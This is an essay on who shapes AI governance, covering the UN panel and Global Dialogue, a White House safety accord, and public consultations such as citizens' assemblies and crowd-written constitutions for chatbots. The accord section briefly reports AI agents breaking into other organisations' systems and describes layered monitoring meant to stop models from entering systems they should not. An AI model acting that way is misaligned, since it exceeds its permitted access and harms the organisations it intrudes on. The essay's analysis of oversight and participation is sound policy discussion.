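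Membership seems to have helped Kenya be heard on at least one subject. In 2025, Singapore led an exercise in which several of the institutes tested models together in ten languages, including Swahili. The exercise mainly checked whether the models' safeguards worked outside English, so it would not have caught the mistake about antibiotics. One exercise also gives little basis for confidence in a continent with perhaps 2,000 languages.

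The network also can't stop a company from releasing a model. Even the American institute has a limited role at home. It had testing agreements with five large developers by May 2026, but a presidential order of 2 June set up a separate system in which developers may give the government early access to their models. Tanner and colleagues note that the order put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and left the institute's parent agency with a consultative role. Kenya can't expect much power from membership in the network if the US government can bypass its own institute.

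Orembo proposes a regional safety institute under the African Union because Africa's 54 countries could not all build and staff an expert laboratory, but they could pool the few specialists they have. Civil society groups would be part of it because they often encounter harms from AI before officials hear of them.

Critics may object that American companies would not show such an institute their unreleased models. That would matter for research on biological weapons, where a test after release may come too late, but much less for the harms Orembo worries about most. The institute could test whether a translation app confuses medicines with poisons by using the public version of the app, some speakers of the language and a pharmacist. The African Union could begin that work without anyone's permission, though it would need funding. If the institute published its results, health ministries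 could refuse to buy a product that failed, which would give them some power over the developer.

### How the UN chose its panel

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025, along with a regular meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. An open call for panel members drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the UN's *FAQ*. Two UN agencies and the UN's digital technology office reviewed the candidates. The Secretary-General then proposed a list of 40 people, 19 women and 21 men, with at most two from any country.

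The table sorts the names in the UN's *Panel Members* into the UN's regional groups. The population shares are rough.

| Regional group | Members | Share of panel | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others (including North America, Australia, Israel and Türkiye) | 15 | 38% | 12% |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 25% | 57% |
| Africa | 8 | 20% | 19% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 10% | 8% |
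| Eastern Europe | 3 | 8% | 4% |

The panel is far more balanced by sex than the AI safety field. Africa's share of members matches its share of the world's population. If all seats were proportional to population, though, Asia-Pacific would have about 23 members and the Western group five. A scientific panel doesn't have to be proportional, because expertise isn't spread evenly.

Nationality is also an imperfect guide to what a member knows. Four of the eight Africans hold posts at universities in Luxembourg, Zurich, Princeton and Canada. They may keep close ties with home, as the member from Burkina Faso does through an AI centre he helped to found there. But a professor at Princeton is unlikely to use a Senegalese clinic's software every week. Four members, one of them an Ethiopian based in Kenya, work for Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. Members must disclose such interests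 and serve in a personal capacity.

In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed all 40 panel members by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegate called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach". Uruguay's delegate, who spoke for the main bloc of developing countries and China, regretted that the United States had forced a vote. Ukraine abstained because the Russian member helps to manage a state-owned bank, according to the UN record of the meeting.

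The vote is one of the few clear cases of poorer countries changing an outcome. The panel went ahead even though the most powerful country in AI objected. Its first report also took up poorer countries' concerns, finding that AI's risks fall disproportionately on the Global South and that systems are least predictable where developers have little local data. But the majority won control of a panel whose members may not set rules or prescribe policy. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no recommendations because they thought these would politicise the panel's evidence.

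### What the Global Dialogue produced

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers, and more than 1,000 organisations. Tanner and colleagues write that all 193 member states took part, but the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists 163 delegations, so at least 30 members were probably absent. In the transcript of the UN's *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, one of the organisers tells the audience that "every region, every level of development, is represented here". That may be true of regions despite the probable absences.

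People who couldn't travel had other ways to take part. The organisers consulted for six months, including on how the dialogue itself should work, and received more than 1,500 written submissions. According to Aneja and Gupta's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), over half of the suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other group.

Orembo reports that in the session on safety, Pakistan's delegate complained that a small group of countries and companies writes the safety standards. Costa Rica's science minister said that if the computers are concentrated in a few places, the evidence about their risks will be too. The session was officially about making national rules compatible, so delegates did not have to agree on what those rules should treat as a danger.

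The main product was a summary by the two co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists its four areas of growing agreement:

- AI could do much good if countries weigh its risks and build their own capacity.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries benefit, and closing them needs investment.
- Governments and companies must respect human rights, and above all protect children.
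- No government or company can govern AI alone.

Capacity-building, which governments had ranked first, appears in two of the four areas. Safety, which most of the other groups had ranked first, has no area of its own, although protecting children is part of it. Governments therefore shaped more of the result, even though civil society wrote the most submissions. This is unsurprising at a meeting between states, but it means that the number of submissions from a group is a poor measure of its influence.

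Aneja and Gupta, of the research group Digital Futures Lab, welcome the consultation but doubt that it will lead to anything. The UN has no authority to turn the discussion into enforceable commitments, and researchers had documented many of the harms years earlier. They want regional meetings to have the money and mandate to set the dialogue's priorities, and a formal way for evidence from affected communities to enter its findings. The General Assembly has provided for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, which leaves little time for these changes.

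They also regret the absence of the United States, which in fact sent a White House science adviser to speak, but nobody more senior. The United States has little need to take such a meeting seriously, because it is home to most of the leading AI companies and so has influence over AI whether or not it attends.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads or senior officers of six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed a one-page accord. It followed a series of incidents in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists its four layers of control:

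1. The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and stops them from getting into computer systems they should not enter.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the whole process.

The accord names cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack as dangers, but not discrimination or lost jobs. It is voluntary, though its text adds that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later, as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

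The guests named in AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) are all executives or officials. Palantir's Shyam Sankar, a critic of the AI safety advocates, was also at the White House but did not sign the accord. None of the reports mentions anyone from a union, a consumer group or another country's government.

Even as a signatory, Dario Amodei got only part of what he had asked for from the accord, which provided outside evaluators but not a slower pace. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that he called it only "a start". David Sacks, by contrast, said that the companies were accepting responsibility.

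On 9 September, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition asked Trump to release the framework for government access to new models under his June order. The signatories wanted to read the document, which anyone needs to do before objecting to it, but were not asking for a vote or a seat.

Outsiders gained a chance to contribute in October, when Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. The force is to work with consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, among others, and report within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). But the companies plan to act slightly sooner. At a meeting on 3 December, they agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, as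 reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. If the 120 days run from the announcement on 4 October, the report is due on 1 February, when the standards a church might object to would already be in force.

### Should the powerful agree first?

The accord's defenders can point to its speed. It took about nine weeks to go from signatures to dates for auditors, whereas the UN needed almost a year to get from a resolution to its first meeting. The number of parties that have to agree explains part of the difference. If each party independently has a 99 percent chance of accepting a draft, six parties will all accept it 94 percent of the time, but 163 parties will do so only 19 percent of the time.

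A treaty on superintelligence would achieve very little if the United States and China both rejected it, however many other countries signed. Tanner and colleagues cite the UN panel's estimate that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent. They also summarise a discussion in which experts doubted that the General Assembly would produce anything substantial in September unless the two countries cooperated on specific problems.

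The 1963 ban on testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere is a good precedent for letting a few countries agree first. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union settled it in less than two weeks that July, after years of slow talks in larger groups. More than 100 other countries later joined. For most of them, a quick agreement among three powers was better than a fair procedure that let the fallout continue. If AI safety advocates are right about the danger, the same reasoning applies to a rule against releasing a model that nobody can control.

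But a small group doesn't necessarily have the right members. The United States and China are mostly building separate groups. Washington's Pax Silica, an initiative on chips and minerals, had 24 signatories by the summer of 2026, and 29 countries, none of them Western, had signed up to China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization. Neither group includes both main powers, so neither can produce the agreement that is supposed to come first. The six companies at the White House also shared an interest in light rules. They may have agreed quickly because there were few of them, or because the accord required little that they opposed. Six unions might have agreed just as quickly on something very different.

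The voting rule matters as much as the number of members. The General Assembly appointed its panel over American objections because it needed only a majority. It could not have imposed a rule on American companies because the US government would refuse to enforce it, and adding or removing a hundred smaller countries would not change that.

An agreement among a small group is also easier to defend on questions where everyone's interests coincide, such as how to stop models from hacking hospitals. But the all-affected principle gives countries that could lose access to models a claim to a say in decisions about that access. Some members of Pax Silica joined mainly for access to American models, and after the US government held up the release of one, they asked for reassurance that they would keep that access.

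Countries can win better terms by staying out of a treaty at first. In 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. China and India stayed out, arguing that rich countries had caused most of the damage and that substitutes would be expensive. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to help poorer countries pay, and China and India then joined.

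China and India had leverage because they could have gone on making the chemicals. Most countries can't make a similar threat because they can't build an advanced AI model, but some could bargain with their minerals, large markets, or land and electricity for data centres. Trump suggested that if Americans kept opposing data centres, the companies would have to build them overseas. Governments of the countries where the companies wanted to build could ask for a say over the models in return for planning permission, and they would get better terms if they asked together.

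## Asking the public how AI should behave and be governed

A government that gains a say over AI models still has to find out what its citizens want from them. Since 2023, several AI companies, universities and public bodies have tried asking people directly. Some pick a few dozen people by lottery and give them several days to agree on proposals. Others have a thousand people vote online on short statements, or ask people in many countries which of a model's answers they prefer. These methods record what people think now, whereas coherent extrapolated volition would have an AI work out what they would want if they were wiser.

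### Forty people and a lottery

A citizens' assembly uses a lottery because an open invitation attracts mostly people who already care about the subject. In November 2025 the AI centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held one with the University of Geneva for French-speaking Switzerland. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how the organisers chose the members:

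1. The Federal Statistical Office drew 7,000 addresses at random, balanced by age and sex.
2. The organisers sent each address a questionnaire, and 734 people answered.
3. Of those, 177 said they could give up four days.
4. The organisers set targets for age, sex, education and political outlook, then drew 40 people in a weighted lottery that came as close to the targets as it could.

The weighting partly corrected for who volunteered. People well to the right politically were 11.2 percent of those who answered the questionnaire, 6.8 percent of the volunteers and 8.1 percent of the assembly. No weighting could correct for the nine in ten people who never answered, some of whom probably felt they knew too little about AI.

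On the first weekend, members heard from experts and politicians and chose their subjects. On the second, they drafted and approved 20 proposals, which nobody had promised to carry out. These included a federal AI office, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for work made by humans and an independent body to audit AI.

In the questionnaire, 63 percent of respondents were very or extremely worried that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, slightly more than were worried about jobs. The assembly's opening statement calls for limits on what AI may decide by itself, but none of the 20 proposals mentions testing the most advanced models or slowing development. Advocates therefore can't count on an informed public to make preventing catastrophe its top priority, at least when assembly members choose the agenda themselves.

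The result also depends on whom the members hear. One of the main speakers was a professor from the centre that organised the event, and the assembly asked for lasting public funding for AI research, citing EPFL as one example. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, so they didn't feel steered. Outsiders would still find the result easier to trust if the host had less at stake.

Other assemblies have had no more power. The Belgian presidency of the EU Council ran a citizens' panel on AI in 2024. The Innovation in Politics Institute described it as the first consultation on AI by an EU institution. Later, about 150 randomly selected people from all 27 member states gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on democracy, with AI as one of several topics. The Commission said the recommendations would "inform" its work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher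 safeguards for democracy*. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports that 99 officials, health workers, academics and others recommended a permanent British assembly after a day of discussion, but the government doesn't have to create one.

### A thousand people write rules for a chatbot

Online voting reaches more people for less money, and in 2023 Anthropic used it to train a model. The company's method, Constitutional AI, starts from a written list of principles called a constitution. A model picks which of two draft answers better fits a principle, and training makes answers like that one more likely. Anyone can read the principles and dispute them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) considers this method more transparent than the usual one, which relies on thousands of unexplained choices by paid raters.

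Anthropic's partner was the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops ways for the public to influence AI. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but it could not match them by race (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). The researchers also screened out people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. In a survey that March, only 58 percent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT, so the filter may have excluded a large group of people whom AI will also affect.

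Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's statements. They had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples, seven of them based on Anthropic's own constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and demands that a constitution can't meet, such as reporting crimes, which left 275 statements.

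Polis sorts people into opinion groups by how they vote, without using information about who they are. It found two groups here. The published chart shows 708 members in one and 386 in the other, a total of 1,094 people instead of 1,002.

### Counting so that a minority matters

Huang and colleagues did not simply keep the statements with the most support. They used group-informed consensus, which multiplies the approval rates of the opinion groups:

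score = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

Suppose 1,000 people vote on two rules, with 800 of them in group A and 200 in group B.

| | Approval in A | Approval in B | Approval overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 85% | 20% | 72% | 0.17 |
| Rule 2 | 65% | 70% | 66% | 0.455 |

A plain majority count ranks Rule 1 first, although four in five members of group B don't support it. Multiplying puts Rule 2 well ahead, because a low rate in any group drags down the whole score. (Polis also adds one imaginary vote on each side in every group, so that a handful of votes can't produce a rate of 0 or 100 percent. With groups this large, that changes the scores by less than 0.003.)

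*Alignment as Jurisprudence* calls the process a kind of majority rule, which is unfair because the formula gives group B as much weight as a group four times its size. But the formula protects only minorities who vote alike on many subjects. If deaf people made up 2 percent of each group and all opposed a rule that everyone else liked, the rule would score 0.96 and pass easily. The formula can also give a small group too much power. Twenty people who formed their own group could block a rule that the other 980 wanted.

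The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's constitution. The lowest score they accepted was 0.723, which a rule reaches if about 85 percent of each group agrees with it. Both invented rules would have scored too low to be included. A cutoff this high favours rules that hardly anyone disputes, so the list is a poor guide to what Americans would accept on subjects that divide them.

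The scores near the bar were also imprecise. On average, a statement received at most about 139 votes, perhaps 50 of them from the smaller group. With 50 votes, an approval rate of 85 percent could easily be ten points too high or too low.

### How the public's model behaved

About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's, which drew partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The public's rules put more weight on objectivity, presenting all sides and serving people with disabilities. They mostly described behaviour to encourage, while Anthropic's more often described behaviour to avoid.

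The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The models did about equally well on tests of general knowledge (72.3 percent for the public's model, 72.4 for the company's) and school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2). On a test for social stereotypes, the public's model was less biased in all nine categories, and the difference was comparatively large for disability.

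Human raters found the two models about equally helpful. They rated the company's model 22 points higher for harmlessness, on a scale like the one used to rank chess players. That lead corresponds to winning about 53 percent of comparisons and was barely statistically significant. The paper's text uses "harmlessness" for this score but its table uses "harmfulness", so it is slightly uncertain which model raters found less harmful.

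When the researchers asked the models questions from opinion polls, the public's model matched the views of every American political group less well than the company's did, by two to three percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public's model declined to give an opinion more often. People had asked for an impartial assistant, so a model that follows their rules can answer polls differently than they would.

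Nobody measured how faithfully the model followed each rule, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that this was still unknown for models trained on constitutions. The lower bias is encouraging, but comparing one pair of models can't show that rules from the public generally produce fairer models.

In March 2024 Anthropic reported that it had added a principle from the experiment, on accessibility for people with disabilities, to the constitution for Claude 3. It had no obligation to add any, and it chose which one to take. In January 2026 it published a much longer document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which credits company staff, several Claude models and outside reviewers. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* summarises the document's answer to who has the last word as "Anthropic decides", and objects that such a thorough text makes questions for legislatures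 look settled. An article in Lawfare says the document seems to invite public review but leaves open whether reviewers will ever have authority to change it.

### Asking in many countries

OpenAI's equivalent of a constitution is its Model Spec. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people who could read English, from 19 countries and a third of them in the United States, each ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 sensitive prompts and explained their choices. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers by the Spec, and its rankings agreed with people's about 80 percent of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement on pairs of answers, random ranking would have produced 50 percent agreement. The company also warns that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec, which could inflate the figure.

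The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and a reasoning model turned them into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest, after weighing risks that participants hadn't considered, such as large-scale political manipulation. OpenAI did not check with participants that the final proposals matched what they had meant. It published the data, and *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) later provided a further dataset that records people's reasons as well as their rankings.

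*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) covers more countries. Its 1,500 participants came from 75 countries and included samples matched to the British and American censuses. They held about 8,000 conversations with 21 models, many on controversial subjects, and rated the answers. Americans raised abortion more often than people in almost every other region, and older people asked more about elections while young adults asked more about relationships and finding work. Some models moved several places in the rankings depending on which region's participants judged them, so a company's choice of the best model could depend on which country its raters came from. But all the participants were English-speaking crowdworkers, who may have more in common with one another than with their neighbours.

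In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) used representative samples totalling 15,000 people in five countries and found that people's preferences varied far more than the answers of leading models. The usual way of collecting preferences, which is to have people rank a set of answers, can miss this variation because people can't show that they wanted something else if all the answers are similar. OpenAI tried to avoid this problem by writing three of its four answers to reflect different opinions.

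Findings like these led researchers to propose pluralistic alignment, which means making AI systems serve people with different values instead of one average person. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three versions in 2024. A model asked about assisted dying could set out the range of reasonable views, take whichever perspective the user requests, or give each view as often as a population holds it. The third version is useful for simulating a survey but odd in a conversation, because the answer a user gets would depend on chance.

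Pluralism works for questions that each person can settle separately, such as how frankly a chatbot should discuss religion. It can't settle how fast companies should build superintelligence, because cautious and impatient people in every country would have to live with the same pace.

The Collective Intelligence Project asks about some of these larger questions in its Global Dialogues, which combine international surveys with online discussion led by AI. Its review of 2025, *Democracy and AI*, reports six rounds with over 10,000 participants, while its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports seven rounds with more than 6,000. In one round, 58 percent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives, but only 28 percent agreed that an AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome.

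The Collective Intelligence Project says that Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American safety institutes used the results to shape their AI tests. That would be real influence, but the organisation doesn't say which tests changed. Its funders include Google's charitable arm and the Future of Life Institute, and it lists Anthropic and OpenAI as partners. A reader of the review complained that the organisers control the topics and who takes part, and that people who dislike structured discussions are never heard.

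Some of its other work comes closer to what Liz Orembo wants for Africa. In India, local workers helped write and check more than 25,000 test questions in 11 languages, covering health care, farming, education and law. A health ministry can use such tests to see which model to avoid, though they don't collect people's views on how AI should behave in principle.

### Telling influence from show

*Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, by Mona Sloane and colleagues, is the best-known warning about participation-washing, or consultation for show. They pointed out that machine learning already depends on unacknowledged participation, as when people label photographs for free to prove to a website that they aren't robots. Consulting people can exploit them in the same way if a company gains data and a good reputation while the people consulted gain nothing. Sloane and colleagues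 wanted lasting relationships in which communities share power.

Abeba Birhane and colleagues argued in *Power to the People?* (2022) that participation should not replace democratic government. One of their examples is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that collected recordings from its community to build speech recognition and kept control of the data. The community could refuse to give the recordings to a company, a power that participants in the Anthropic and OpenAI exercises did not have.

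A few questions help to tell influence from show.

| Question | Anthropic and partner, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 | Swiss assembly, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could participants raise their own subjects? | Yes, if they concerned a chatbot's behaviour | Only in comments on OpenAI's prompts | Yes |
| Did they approve the final wording? | No | No | Yes |
| Did anyone have to act on the result? | No | No | No |
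| Could participants stop a decision they disliked? | No | No | No |
| What changed? | One research model, then one principle for Claude 3 | Parts of the Model Spec | Politicians received proposals |

None of the three was merely for show. Anthropic trained a model as it had told participants it would, and OpenAI admitted which steps it had left out. But both companies asked about a chatbot's manners and opinions, not about whether they should build a more powerful system. A company gives up little by following the public's wishes on the first subject while it decides the second alone.

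### Two ways to give the answer force

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes using the government's buying power. A lottery would pick a representative council of 100 Americans for two-year terms. After three months of training, they would choose three constitutions from those submitted by companies, researchers and the public. Each public submission would need 100,000 signatures. A company could ignore the result, but it could not then sell models to the federal government.

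This would give the public much more power than any exercise so far. The organisers would still decide a lot, since experts in government and industry would write the training material and the federal testing centre would assess the candidate constitutions. Large companies could also submit polished drafts more easily than citizens could collect 100,000 signatures. And the council would represent only Americans, though people everywhere use the models.

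In the essay *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and her co-author Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, call for a citizens' assembly that represents all humanity and is independent of governments and AI companies. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, in which hunters can work together to catch a stag, which they all prefer, but each will settle for a hare if he doubts that the others will stay at their posts. They argue that America and China would likewise both prefer a shared slowdown to a race, but neither trusts the other to slow down. Inspectors could check that both keep to the agreed pace, but a rival government won't be reassured by inspectors whom the companies hire and who use the companies' own definitions of danger, so Landemore and Tang want a witness that all sides can believe.

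A global assembly could plausibly be more neutral than such inspectors. But the argument works only if each government prefers a shared slowdown to winning. A president who would rather lead will race even if he trusts his rival completely. The assembly would also need access to laboratories and chips, which only governments and companies can grant. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to bring such assemblies into international negotiations, published recommendations in July 2026 for the UN's next dialogue, where citizens could at least put their views to governments.

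### Whether taking part changes minds

Rose (2026) argues in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that consulting the public would ease anxiety about AI and boost its adoption. The Swiss assembly gives this some support. The 39 members who answered an exit survey reported, on average, a more favourable view of AI than before, a statistically significant change. The change may have come from the experts' talks, the company of the other members or having a say.

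None of these programmes shows that taking part changed anyone's support for safety measures. The summary of the Swiss survey covers opinions of AI, and someone who comes to like AI more may also want stricter rules for it. Research on fair procedure in other fields has produced conflicting results on whether a chance to speak makes people more willing to accept a decision they dislike.

To test whether taking part in an assembly raises support for an AI measure, and why, researchers could randomly divide volunteers into three groups. One would join an assembly on a specific measure, such as a licence for training very powerful models, one would only read the assembly's briefing papers, and one would do neither. If support rose equally in the first two groups, information would explain the increase. If it rose more in the assembly, deliberation or having a say probably mattered. The researchers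 could then repeat the study with a government that had promised to adopt the assembly's decision, to see whether the power to decide made a difference.
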